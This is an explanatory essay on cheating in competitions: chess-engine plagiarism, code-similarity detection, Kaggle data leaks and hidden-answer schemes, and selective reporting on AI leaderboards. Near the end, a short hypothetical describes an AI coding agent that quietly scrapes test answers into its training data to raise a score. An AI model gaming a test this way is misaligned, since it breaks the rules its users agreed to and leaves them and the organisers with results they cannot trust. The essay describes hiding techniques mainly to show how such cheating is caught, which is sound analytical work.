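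The ICGA had used the rule before. In 2003 it banned the program List from the tournament because its author refused to let anyone inspect the code. In 2006 two experts separately examined Lion++ 1.5 and concluded that it wasn't original work, so the ICGA removed it after four rounds. Its programmers had credited Fabien Letouzey, who wrote the chess program Fruit, in their code comments. They had been told to name their sources in the "application details" and thought "application" meant the program, not the form. The ICGA accepted this explanation and let them enter a later tournament with a different program.

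### How the panel compared Rybka with Fruit and Crafty

Fruit came second in the 2005 championship, and Letouzey released its source code under the GPL, a licence that lets others reuse code on certain conditions. Vasik Rajlich released Rybka 1.0 beta in December 2005, about six months after Fruit 2.1 came out. Rybka's Elo rating had risen from roughly 2064 to 2919 in little over a year. On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score about 64%. Rybka won the championship every year from 2007 to 2010.

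Suspicion grew partly because of a third program, Strelka, which appeared in 2007 and gave the same analysis as Rybka in many positions. Strelka's author said it was based on Fruit. When Strelka's source code came out, Rajlich said the program was obviously a clone of Rybka. Letouzey examined Strelka and described it as a complete rewrite of Fruit's algorithms with some new ideas. If he and Rajlich were both right, Rybka and Fruit had to be closely related, unless Strelka had taken different parts from each.

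In January 2011 Letouzey published an open letter about the matter, and in March he and thirteen other programmers made a formal complaint. The ICGA appointed a secretariat of three to investigate and admitted 34 people to a panel of experts. Rajlich had never released Rybka's source code, so the investigators worked from the program files he had distributed. Such files contain machine instructions without the original comments or most of the names. The investigators had to work out what each group of instructions calculated and then look for the same calculation in Fruit's source.

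The panel concentrated on the evaluation function, the part of a chess program that scores positions. Fruit and Rybka 1.0 beta used identical formulas to value five of the six types of piece by the square they stood on, and very similar formulas for the king. Both programs used the same methods to count piece mobility and calculate attacks on the king, and they treated isolated pawns, doubled pawns and rooks on the seventh rank identically. The panel's technical summary put Rybka's evaluation 7.5 standard deviations from those of other programs but found it nearly identical to Fruit's. That figure does not justify assigning a tiny probability to Rybka's innocence, because chess features are not independent and someone had to choose which ones to count.

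An early version of Rybka contained hundreds of lines that appeared to match Crafty, an open-source program by Robert Hyatt. They included obsolete code and tests that no longer made sense, which Hyatt had left in by accident. Two programmers are very unlikely to leave the same useless fragments in the same places, whereas they may find the same good way to value a rook independently or read about it in the same article. The Crafty material is therefore more convincing evidence of copying than the Fruit material, but it came from versions older than the one that first played in the championship, in 2006. It shows how Rajlich had worked earlier, and the case about the championship entries depended mainly on Fruit.

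Sixteen of the 34 panel members voted, and all 16 found that Rybka had broken the rules. The ICGA's officers then reached a unanimous guilty verdict, and five of them decided the punishment. On 28 June 2011 the ICGA disqualified Rybka from five championships, reassigned its four titles and a shared second place from 2006, and banned Rajlich for life. Some officers had preferred a ten-year ban.

### Shared ideas or copied code

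The most detailed defence of Rajlich came from Søren Riis, a computer scientist in London who also moderated the Rybka forum. ChessBase's *ICGA/Rybka controversy* (2012) summarises his articles, in which he argued that the developers of nearly all strong programs had learned from Fruit, and listed ten substantive differences between Rybka's and Fruit's evaluation functions. He also attacked the side-by-side listings in the evidence. Nobody on the panel had Rybka's source code, so the Rybka code in the listings had been reconstructed from machine instructions, and Riis said the reconstruction had been made to look like Fruit.

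The objection to the listings is partly reasonable. A person who translates machine instructions back into readable code chooses the names and layout, and may choose Fruit's if they have its code open. But a choice of names can't make two programs use the same formula, so the objection is weaker against the overlap in what the programs calculate. The ten differences don't settle the matter either, since a programmer who starts from someone else's work usually changes some of it.

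Levy considered Rybka a derivative of Fruit, though he told ChessBase that the dispute was "not an issue about verbatim copying". Fruit stored the board as an array of squares, whereas Rybka used bitboards, 64-bit numbers with one bit for each square, so Rajlich would have had to rewrite any code he took. Rajlich held that a program's source code is original if its author typed it.

Letouzey's letter suggests a useful line between these views. He considered it normal to take a couple of ideas from another program, but compared rewriting its whole set of algorithms to translating a text. Rajlich had said that he "took many things" from Fruit's source code, and guessed that Rybka would have been only 20 rating points weaker without it. On the panel's evidence, what he took looks more like a translation of one large part of Fruit than a few ideas. Rybka was still stronger than Fruit, by 92 points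 on one list that Levy cited, so Rajlich had added a good deal of his own.

ChessBase pressed Levy on how many copied lines would make a program a derivative. He declined to give a number and said it depended on what the copied code did. He said copying a procedure for evaluating pawns would be too much, while one clever line probably wouldn't be noticed. A fixed number would have been easy to evade, but without any written standard, entrants couldn't know in advance what they had to list on the form.

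Krzysztof Siewicz, a specialist in free-software law whom van den Herik and colleagues consulted, distinguished the tournament's rule from copyright law. Copyright protects the way a programmer expresses an idea in code, but not the idea itself. A contest may set a stricter rule and exclude a program that uses someone else's algorithm, even if every line of code is new. Siewicz thought Rybka, as the panel described it, had broken Fruit's licence and probably copyright law too.

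Rybka might have been ineligible even if Rajlich had declared that it was based on Fruit. Levy said that Rajlich would also have needed Letouzey's permission and that only one program based on Fruit could have played. Under RoboCup's rules, a dozen teams can enter with B-Human's walking code if each has added enough code of its own. The chess rule was designed to find the best independent programmer, so entrants who disclosed borrowed code could lose their place. This gave them a strong reason to leave the form blank.

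### Whether the procedure was fair

ChessBase put several complaints about the procedure to Levy. Rival programmers sat on the panel, and some of its members had been attacking Rajlich online for years. Hyatt, whose program Rajlich was accused of copying, was one of the three people who ran the investigation and wrote the report. The ICGA kept every voter's name secret except that of Ken Thompson, a co-author of the Unix operating system. Riis also objected that fewer than half of the panel had voted for a guilty verdict, and asked whether anyone had set the required number of votes beforehand.

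Levy replied that few people understood chess programs well enough to judge the evidence, and that at most three of the sixteen voters were active competitors. Without those three votes, the result would have been 13 to 0. He described the panel as advisory, with the ICGA's officers making the final decision. Between February and June 2011, Rajlich had received at least six messages inviting him to respond, and he could have joined the panel or sent his own experts, but he declined.

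Rajlich stayed silent, so it is hard to say that the ICGA denied him a hearing, but his silence doesn't resolve the complaint about who ran the investigation. Hyatt could have given evidence about Crafty without also helping to write the report. The ICGA's account is also inconsistent about when the panel voted. Levy insisted to ChessBase that the vote came before the secretariat wrote its report, while van den Herik and colleagues put it after the report was complete.

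The punishment also went further than the technical evidence. The panel examined versions up to Rybka 2.3.2a, which Rajlich confirmed was a fair stand-in for the 2007 entry. The ICGA did not extensively analyze the later versions, 3 and 4, but still cancelled the titles for 2008, 2009 and 2010. Levy reasoned that an earlier discovery would have led to an earlier ban, so those programs would never have played. That reasoning may justify removing the titles, but it doesn't show that the later programs contained Fruit's code. In 2015 the Ethics Commission of FIDE, the international chess federation, gave the ICGA a warning over its treatment of Rajlich, though this doesn't change the similarity between the two evaluation functions.

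By 2013 the ICGA had rewritten Rule 2 to make future cases easier to investigate. Entrants must keep a copy of their source code for at least a year after the tournament. The director may test the compiled program for similarity to others and send the code to experts, while taking reasonable steps to keep it confidential. For the 2013 championship, the ICGA also circulated the list of applicants in April and gave them two weeks to object to one another's programs. The duty to keep the code is probably the most useful of these changes, because the investigators of Rybka did not have its source code.

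### Comparing code automatically

In the Rybka case, many skilled people spent months comparing programs by hand. Van den Herik and colleagues discuss a less laborious scheme by Paolo Ciancarini and Gian Piero Favini. It first compares source code using the kind of software universities use to check student assignments. The software scores the evaluation, search and other parts separately, and people examine only the programs it flags.

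Many such tools use a method called winnowing, which Saul Schleimer, Daniel Wilkerson and Alex Aiken published in 2003. The software first turns each program into tokens, the smallest meaningful units of code, and replaces every variable name with the same symbol so that renaming has no effect. It then converts every run of k consecutive tokens into a number called a hash, with identical runs always giving identical hashes. It slides a window of w hashes along the resulting list and keeps the smallest hash in each window. These hashes are the program's fingerprints, and the more of them two programs share, the more similar the programs are.

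Take k = 3 and w = 4, and suppose that one program contains the instruction "if score > best: best = score". With V for any variable, the tokens are

if, V, >, V, :, V, =, V

These eight tokens contain six runs of three. A second program has the three-token line "count += 1", followed by the same instruction with different variable names. A third has the comparison written the other way round, as "if best < score". The table gives each run a made-up hash.

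| Program | Hashes in order | Fingerprints kept |
|---|---|---|
| First | 71, 23, 58, 40, 85, 12 | 23, 12 |
| Second, with new names and an extra line | 64, 37, 90, 71, 23, 58, 40, 85, 12 | 37, 23, 12 |
| Third, with the comparison turned round | 66, 31, 77, 40, 85, 12 | 31, 12 |

The smallest hashes in the first program's three windows are 23, 23 and 12, so the software keeps 23 and 12. Both also appear among the second program's fingerprints, despite the new names and the extra line. If the software had kept every fourth hash instead, the three hashes from the extra line would have shifted the positions and hidden the match.

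Winnowing always catches a shared run of at least w + k − 1 tokens, which is six in this example. A run of that length contains w overlapping sequences of k tokens, and their hashes fill one window in both programs. The two windows have the same smallest hash, so the software keeps that hash for both programs. Raising w saves storage, since the method keeps about 2/(w + 1) of all hashes on long files, but it also lengthens the shortest copy that is sure to be caught.

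The third program is a small rewrite of the first. It does the same job, but the longest run the two share is now only five tokens, so the guarantee no longer applies. One fingerprint, 12, still matches. It stands for "V = V", and almost every program sets one variable equal to another somewhere, so this match is not evidence of copying. Real tools use longer runs to avoid accidental matches, but a copier can break up longer runs more easily with small edits.

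Common base code causes the opposite error. Suppose that two RoboCup teams each combine B-Human's 150,000 lines with 10,000 lines of their own. A tool that compared the complete programs would report them as about 94% alike, even if neither team had seen the other's work. If one team then copied 2,000 of the other's lines, the figure would rise only to 95%. If the tool removed the base code first, the same copying would raise the figure from 0% to 20%. Organisers can remove the base code only if they know what it is, so even an automated check needs honest declarations or a good collection of older programs.

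Winnowing would probably have found the blocks from Crafty if the ICGA had obtained Rybka's source code. It might well have missed the resemblance to Fruit, since moving an evaluation function to bitboards changes most of the tokens but keeps the chess knowledge. Language models have made such rewriting much easier. Van den Herik and colleagues also raised a harder case, in which a program uses machine learning to imitate a rival. They preferred to reserve "derived" for direct translation or re-expression of code, and accepted that the definition might need to change.

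### The plagiarism check in MLE-bench

OpenAI applied automated comparison to AI agents in MLE-bench, its 2024 benchmark built from 75 past Kaggle contests. An agent receives a contest's description and data, writes a program and gets a score that can be compared with the human entrants' scores. Many entrants published their solutions as notebooks on Kaggle, so the model behind an agent may have seen them in training.

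MLE-bench includes a plagiarism detector based on Dolos, an open-source tool that uses winnowing. It compares an agent's code with leading public notebooks from the same contest and flags any similarity above 60% for review. Ordinary Kaggle programs share a lot of standard code for loading data and training models, so a much lower threshold would probably flag many honest solutions.

The check is good at finding an agent that reproduces a notebook almost word for word. It is much less informative about an agent that writes new code based on what it has memorised about which model won, which features of the data mattered and how to combine the predictions. The Fruit and Rybka case raised the same difficulty, but here an organiser can't ask the agent's developer to name the source on a form, because the developer may not know which notebooks were in the training data.

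## Hidden answers and forbidden data in Kaggle contests

Comparing programs does little to catch an entrant who writes original code and hides the test answers inside it. Kaggle mainly guards against this by keeping the answers secret, but its contests since 2019 show how that can fail.

### How Kaggle scores an entry

In Kaggle's older format, entrants download the whole test set without its answers and upload a file of predictions. Kaggle scores one part of the file for a public leaderboard during the contest. It keeps the score on the other part private until the end, then uses it to decide the ranking. Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard* explains that Kaggle usually splits the test set at random, or by date in forecasting contests, and doesn't tell entrants which rows are in which part. *Fake or Real* (2025) describes a 2025 European Space Agency contest to tell fake texts from real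 ones, which used 45% of the test texts for the public score and the rest for the private score.

The split discourages entrants from tuning a program to the public score, but it doesn't show where the predictions came from. An entrant in the Space Agency's contest could have read the texts and labelled them by hand, because Kaggle received only the labels.

Code competitions partly solve this problem. Entrants submit their program in a document called a notebook, and Kaggle runs it. Entrants see only a sample of the test data, which Kaggle replaces with the real test set when it runs the notebook. A contest may also limit running time, outside data and internet access, according to a copy of Kaggle's help text on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Everyone gets the same hardware allowance, so the winning programs tend to be much simpler than in other contests.

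Kaggle contests often let a team use outside data if it is free to every other entrant and the team announces it on the contest's forum. Kaggle also forbids teams from sharing code privately with each other, since one person's work could otherwise take several places in the ranking. DrivenData's *Where's Whale-do?* has the same ban and limits each participant to one account.

All this depends on the answers staying secret, and organisers often reveal them by accident. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to find artificial alien signals in radio-telescope data. The organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels and left the timestamps unchanged, so entrants could predict the labels from the timestamps. In an earthquake-prediction contest, a few teams found a research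 paper with a graph and summary statistics of the test data.

Sometimes the answers are public before the contest starts. Entrants in a contest to predict buildings' energy use found that one site's supposedly private readings were online. According to *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020), the organisers removed that site from the final scoring, and entrants eventually shared all the public data on the forum. This was a good outcome, but the organisers needed someone to tell them about the leak.

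### The PetFinder winner

PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet-adoption website, ran a Kaggle contest that ended in March 2019. Entrants predicted from an animal's online profile how soon someone would adopt it. The site wanted to use the winning programs to help shelters write more appealing profiles. On 10 April PetFinder.my (2019) congratulated the "well-deserved winners" among 2,000 teams and said it would work with them to put their solutions to use. The first prize of $10,000 went to BestPetting, a team of three that included Pavel Pleskov, who held Kaggle's highest rank, Grandmaster.

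BestPetting had obtained answers to the test. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the team probably collected them automatically from Kaggle or PetFinder.my. Sarah Khatry, a data scientist at the software company DataRobot, names PetFinder.my's website as the source. The team disguised the answers as outside data in its entry. It encoded each one in what looked like a random row identifier, and spread the decoding code over many layers of functions with dull names such as "get_dict" and "process". The program used a true answer for only one pet in ten, to avoid a suspiciously perfect result.

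Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian who was still at school when the contest ended, came sixth and volunteered to help PetFinder.my build the winning solutions into its website. PetFinder.my wanted to know how to improve a profile, but the programs only predicted adoption speed, so the work was slow and he had to understand the code in detail. He found the hidden answers nine months after the contest closed. He told Vice that several people had volunteered but, as far as he knew, only he had kept going.

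Kaggle disqualified BestPetting in January 2020 and permanently banned Pleskov, saying the evidence pointed to him as the main person responsible. He apologised on behalf of the team and said he intended to return the prize money. He also lost his job at H2O.ai, a software company that advertises the Grandmasters it employs, although he had entered the contest before joining. Pleskov said it was "never about the money" but about Kaggle points and becoming number one. If so, the threat of losing the prize would have done little on its own to deter him, and losing his rank and account was the more relevant penalty.

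Minixhofer calculated that without the hidden answers the entry would have scored 0.427526 and come about 100th. Vice gives the winning score as 0.912 out of 1. That is hard to reconcile with the program correcting only one prediction in ten, which would normally remove about a tenth of the error and raise a score of 0.43 to about 0.49. Either the program used more of the answers than Vice describes, or 0.912 was not the winning score. PetFinder.my's founder, Andy Koh, said the team had used only some of the answers to keep its score "realistic", which fits a score near 0.49 better. If the score was 0.912, more than double that of the entry in about 100th place, Kaggle should have examined the program before paying the prize.

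### Checks that could have exposed the answers

Kaggle ran BestPetting's program itself, but the team had collected the answers beforehand and included them in its entry. Running a program without internet access prevents it from looking up answers during the test or sending the test data out, but not from using answers it already contains.

The review of the winning code also missed the hidden answers. A reviewer who skimmed the code would have seen only ordinary-looking functions. To find the answers, a reader had to trace a value through all the layers to its source. Minixhofer had a practical reason to do that, but a reviewer who only needs to confirm that a program works can stop much earlier.

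Some fairly simple tests would have worked better. The table uses Minixhofer's estimate of the score without the answers.

| Check | Honest entry | BestPetting's entry | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun on the same animals | Same score | Same score | One run |
| Rerun with new random identifiers in every file | Same score | Falls to about 0.43 | One run, if somebody thinks of the identifiers |
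| Rerun without the outside data | May fall, depending on how useful the data was | Falls to about 0.43 | One run, and perhaps retraining |
| Run on animals listed after the deadline | Roughly the same score | About 0.43 | Waiting to see when the animals are adopted |

Replacing the identifiers is the neatest of these tests because a random identifier contains no information about an animal, so a legitimate program should make the same predictions with a new one. But the test only works if the answers are in the identifiers, and a team could hide them in the model's weights instead. Removing the outside data can detect answers hidden in more places, but a drop in the score is harder to interpret because honest teams also use outside data to improve their scores.

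Testing the program on enough new animals would expose the cheating, wherever the team had hidden the answers. Suppose an honest program is right about 40% of animals. If a cheat inserts the true answer for one in ten, the program will be right about 46%, since 0.9 × 40 + 10 = 46. On 100 new animals, the standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) is about five percentage points, so a fall from 46% to 40% could easily be chance. On 1,000 new animals, it is about one and a half points, and a six-point fall would be hard to attribute to chance. The reruns avoid this problem because they use the same animals each time.

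Minixhofer proposed making all winning solutions public. Kaggle's rules required an open-source licence, which let others reuse the code if they had it but did not require the team to publish it. Minixhofer called this a loophole that even contest hosts misunderstood, and said that closing it would prevent such incidents. Publishing the code would deter some cheats, since rivals who had narrowly missed a prize would have a strong reason to read it. I doubt it would catch every case, because the disguise got past people who already had the program.

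### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

The dispute in the Deepfake Detection Challenge was about data that the leading team had used openly. Facebook (now Meta) ran the contest on Kaggle from December 2019 to March 2020. Entrants wrote programs to detect videos in which software had replaced one person's face with another's. The prizes totaled $1 million, half of it for first place.

Facebook tested the programs in April and May on 10,000 videos that entrants had never seen. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the winner, Selim Seferbekov, had been fourth on the public leaderboard, and the team in second place had been 37th. When Facebook announced the results on 12 June, it said the top two teams in the preliminary standings had lost their places for using outside data that the rules did not allow.

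The first-place team, All Faces Are Real, used Flickr-Faces-HQ, a public set of photographs, and faces it had collected from YouTube videos. Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* quotes the rule on outside data, which required teams to use data that was free to all participants and to post access to it on the official forum before the entry deadline. The team said that Facebook and Kaggle accepted that it had met this rule, but told it that it had broken a separate one about the documentation winners must provide. Facebook and Kaggle asked for permission from the people who appeared in the data, but the team had none and no way to identify them.

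Facebook said that some of the data "clearly appears to infringe third party rights". The team replied that the videos had a CC-BY licence, which allows commercial use. Both statements could be true, because the licence covers the copyright in a video, and the uploader may not have asked the people in it whether a company could train software on their faces.

Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) report in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* that all 3,426 people Facebook filmed for its own data were paid and agreed to let software alter their faces. The researchers criticise earlier collections for using people without their agreement. Fortune (2020) reported that the contest required Seferbekov to make his algorithm public, so Facebook may also have worried about helping to release a program trained on strangers' faces.

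But Facebook didn't apply the same standard everywhere. Its final test included real and fake clips from the internet, and Meta mentions agreements only with the actors. All five winners started from EfficientNet, an image-recognition network that other researchers had trained, usually on photographs from the web. There are reasons to treat a private test or a widely used network differently from a new collection of faces, but an entrant could not have worked out from the rule on outside data what Facebook would allow.

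The team's complaint about timing is even stronger. Entrants had asked about outside data during the contest, and a question from Seferbekov about YouTube videos went unanswered for three months. Teams had to announce their data before the deadline, so Facebook and Kaggle could have ruled on each source while there was still time to train without it. All Faces Are Real learned of the stricter requirement when it could no longer change its entry. It had little chance of redress because the rules limited any claim to up to $10 in out-of-pocket expenses.

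Meta's final list still puts the team seventh, presumably for another of its submissions, and critics called the decision a "semi-disqualification". The list ranks programs by log loss, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes heavily. First and seventh place were close, at 0.428 and 0.445. Meta also reports that the winner was 65.18% accurate. That figure equals the winner's log loss converted to an average probability (e^−0.42798, a geometric mean), so it seems to be the probability the program typically gave to the right answer, not the share of videos it got right. On the same scale, All Faces Are Real scored 64.06%.

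BestPetting hid its data because any honest description would have disqualified it. All Faces Are Real lost first place over data it says it had declared as the rules required. Treating the second case like the first would be unfair and would encourage entrants to declare as little as possible. It would be better for organizers to give a binding answer on each declared source before the deadline and to date any change to the rules. DrivenData dated a change in a recent contest, marking its section on outside data as updated on 13 February 2026 to clarify the requirements for privately held data.

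### Private scores that entrants could see

In December 2020 Kaggle users noticed that the site was sending them their own private scores while contests were still running. The scores did not appear on the page, but users could find them in the underlying data with their browser's developer tools. Security Report's *Kaggle fixes vulnerability that disclosed private leaderboard data via API* quotes Kaggle as saying that the fault might have existed since 18 November 2019.

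Users could see their own private scores and ranks, but not those of other people or the test answers. An entrant could still cheat by trying many versions of a program and submitting whichever did best on the private part as the final choice. The code in each version might be legitimate, so neither a code review nor a rerun would reveal how the entrant had chosen it.

Kaggle fixed the fault quickly once users reported it. Its preliminary finding was that few people had looked at the scores and that one had used them to gain an advantage in a past contest. It expected the results of most closed contests to stand. Kaggle could presumably see who had requested the data, but every user's browser received it during normal use of the site, so it is hard to tell from such records who read it. The count of one cheat is therefore best taken as a minimum.

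The Deepfake Detection Challenge took place during those 13 months, but this fault could not affect its final ranking. Facebook ran the programs on its separate test set only after the deadline, so no final scores existed to expose while teams could still change their entries. Other organisers can get the same protection by calculating the private scores only after a contest closes.

### Kaggle's rules and AI agents in 2025 and 2026

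By 2025 Kaggle's staff were recommending tests whose answers do not exist until after the deadline. Sculley and colleagues, nearly all of them Kaggle employees, argue that researchers should treat any test as leaked once someone has put it online or sent it to a model over the internet. They describe a contest in which 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet determined. The organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. In the Konwinski Prize, Kaggle froze the submitted programs for three months, then tested them on software problems that people had reported in the meantime.

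A test of this kind would have defeated BestPetting, since nobody can collect the adoption records of animals that are not yet on the website. It would also have taken longer, and some organisers need a winner sooner. Sculley and colleagues argue, less convincingly, that in a contest with thousands of teams someone will quickly discover any leak and share it. This is plausible for a mistake in the data, which every team can examine, but in the PetFinder contest the leak was inside one team's program, and finding it took nine months and a good deal of luck.

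Kaggle does not apply the stricter designs to every contest, so how closely an entry is inspected still depends largely on the contest. In the European Space Agency's 2025 contest, teams uploaded predictions, while the 2026 contest on fraudulent identity documents required teams to freeze their code before they saw the private test images.

AI agents now do much of the work for some entrants. In *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, the data scientist Andrey Lukyanenko describes a three-month contest in 2026 to predict underground geology. His team came 93rd out of more than 6,000. Agents wrote essentially all his code, while he decided what to try and which direction to take. Kaggle has also begun to promote contests for the agents themselves. In the talk *Agent 時代の Kaggle 展望*, Ishihara (2026) quotes Kaggle's Meg Risdal calling for "competitions, but for models and agents".

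Many contest rules already allow this kind of help, although they were written with simpler tools in mind. Terms from The Learning Agency, another contest organiser, let teams use suitably licensed automated machine-learning tools, such as Google AutoML. These tools mainly choose and tune models, whereas a coding agent can also search the web and write the whole program. DrivenData sets a narrower limit in its 2026 contest with sensitive data. Entrants may not give the data to services that store what users upload, such as Codex and ChatGPT, but they may run a downloaded model on their own computers. This rule protects the people in the data while still letting entrants use agents.

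An agent also makes it harder to assign blame. If its user asks for a higher score, it might find the test animals on a public website and add their adoption records to the training data. The user might submit the program without noticing, and could then sincerely sign a statement that the team had followed the rules. Kaggle would have to decide whether that deserved a ban like Pleskov's. It could correct the ranking without deciding this, because the program would do worse on new animals whether or not the user meant to cheat.

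## Repeated attempts and selective reporting on leaderboards

An entrant can get a misleading score by making many honest attempts and reporting only the best, even without access to hidden answers or forbidden data. Inspecting the winning program won't reveal this, just as it wouldn't reveal that an entrant had used the private scores Kaggle exposed.

### The best of 27 attempts

Suppose a model can answer 70% of all questions of some kind, and an organiser tests it on 500 of them. The score will depend partly on which questions the organiser happens to pick. Its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500), or about 2 percentage points.

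Suppose a company has 27 models, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each one on a separate set of 500 questions. On average, the highest of 27 independent scores is about two standard errors above the true value, so the top score will be about 74%. If the company publishes only that score, its model will look about 4 points better than it is.

In practice, companies usually test their variants on the same questions, and variants of one model tend to get the same ones wrong. If the 500 questions happen to be easy, all 27 scores rise together, so choosing the highest score exploits only the luck that differs between variants. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, describe this with a correlation ρ between the scores of any two variants. The luck that differs between variants is proportional to √(1 − ρ). The table applies this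 to the 500-question test.

| Equally good variants tested | Average gain if scores are independent | Gain at a correlation of 0.5 | Gain at a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 2.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 27 | 4.1 points | 2.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 50 | 4.6 points | 3.3 points | 1.5 points |

The right correlation is hard to guess. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on general-knowledge questions and maths problems. The correlation between variants was about 0.9 on individual questions but only 0.46 for their average scores across the two tests. The average weighted both tests equally, and the much shorter maths test, on which the variants agreed less, produced 91% of the random variation. The correlation between average scores rose to 0.92 when the researchers treated whole subjects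 in the general-knowledge test, rather than single questions, as the random sample. For 27 variants in the example above, the gain would be about 3 points at a correlation of 0.46 and about 1 point at 0.92.

A similar bias arises even when every company submits a single model, because the leader of a long ranking was probably lucky as well as good. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks on which 173 models had scores. They estimate that the leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on another leaderboard. In 391 of them, the gap was too small to show that the higher model was better, even assuming no hidden attempts. When gaps are this small, a gain of a point or two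 from selection can easily change the order.

### Publishing only clear improvements

Repeated attempts are more of a problem when entrants can use each score to design the next attempt. An entrant could change a few answers at a time, keep the changes that raise the score, and gradually fit the entry to the test without improving it. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed an algorithm that limits how much an entrant can learn this way. The algorithm uses error rates, where lower is better, and a margin that the organiser sets in advance.

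1. The organiser starts with no published best.
2. When an entry arrives, the organiser calculates its error on the hidden answers.
3. If the error is lower than the published best by more than the margin, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. This becomes the new best.
4. Otherwise the organiser publishes the old best again, and the entrant learns only that the entry was not clearly better.

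With a margin of one point, a team whose entries had errors of 30.2%, 29.6%, 28.7% and 28.3% would see 30%, 30%, 29% and 29%.

If the Ladder publishes a team's new error rate only when it falls by at least one percentage point, the published rate can change at most about 100 times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt proved that, with high probability, the published rate stays close to the true error of the team's best entry so far, however the team chooses its submissions. For k submissions and n test questions, the gap between the two grows no faster than (log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3), while under Kaggle's method it can grow with √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 could therefore multiply the gap by ten under Kaggle's method, but would raise the Ladder's limit by no more than about 26%.

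The guarantee is weak for small tests. For 27 submissions on 500 questions, the theorem ensures only that the published figure is within about 40 points of the truth. The algorithm did much better than this in Blum and Hardt's experiments. A deliberate attack that quickly made Kaggle's public scores inaccurate caused only a small bias in the algorithm's scores. On real entries from a Kaggle contest, the algorithm produced nearly the same leaderboard as Kaggle had.

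No scoring method can fully remove the effect of repeated attempts. Blum and Hardt also proved that the worst-case discrepancy is at least on the order of √(log k ÷ n), even if the entrant fixes every entry in advance. The gain from picking the best of many independent attempts grows at the same rate.

In the simplest version of the Ladder, the organiser keeps a separate best score for each team, so an entrant with several accounts can learn more than the rules intend. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

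### Overfitting in 120 Kaggle contests

Kaggle entrants seem to gain little from seeing public scores repeatedly. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). The two scores usually rose together, whereas public scores would have risen without a matching rise in private scores if entrants had fitted their programs to the public part of the test. Even among the leading entries, the differences were typically below one percentage point. Most of the exceptions had very small tests (one had only 90 public examples) or public and private parts that were not comparable. The researchers suggest using at least 10,000 test examples, and they question whether limits on reusing a test make results more reliable.

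The size of the tests explains much of this. Among contests scored on accuracy, the one with the most submissions (35,247) used 249,344 examples for its public scores. If those submissions were independent and all had a true accuracy of 70%, the best public score would be only about 0.4 percentage points too high. On a 500-question benchmark, the best of 27 such attempts would be about 4 points too high.

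The study therefore doesn't settle whether selective reporting matters on AI leaderboards, which often have smaller tests. Kaggle also bases its final ranking on private scores, so a lucky public score doesn't win a prize, whereas a company that publishes the best of its benchmark results usually has no second test to pass. Roelofs and colleagues could compare the best entries with all the others because Kaggle had kept every submission. Outsiders can't make that comparison if a company publishes one score and withholds 26.

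### Baidu's extra accounts

The ImageNet challenge was a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Its 2015 rules allowed two submissions a week to the test server. ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit would have allowed about 48. If spread evenly, 200 submissions would be about seven per account over 24 weeks, so checking each account separately could have missed most of the excess. The actual submissions were less even, with more than 40 made in five days in March.

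The Register (2015) reported that Baidu had claimed a record error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. AIwire (2015) gives Baidu's earlier figure as 5.98%, so lucky choices probably explain only a small part of its progress. But Baidu led Google by only 0.22 points, so even a small gain could have decided first place.

ImageNet's organizers explained that the team could have picked the best of many nearly identical programs and used the test results to decide what to work on next. Because the second advantage might carry over to later programs, they asked the team to submit nothing for 12 months. Press reports called this a ban. Ren Wu apologised on the team's behalf for what he called a mistake.

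### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores that work much like chess ratings. Developers can also test unreleased models there under anonymous labels and receive the results privately.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed records of about two million of these contests between models. The records covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. The researchers found no private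 variants from academic laboratories.

Meta's public entry also differed from the model the company released for general use. Willison (2025) quotes the site's operator as saying Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operator then added the generally available version to the site.

To measure the benefit of private testing, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the gap, but a developer who published only the higher score would still benefit. If those margins are 95% intervals, the higher of the two scores will be about 6 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, though part of that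 gap may be a real difference in quality.

The researchers' simulations with more variants are less reliable. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20.

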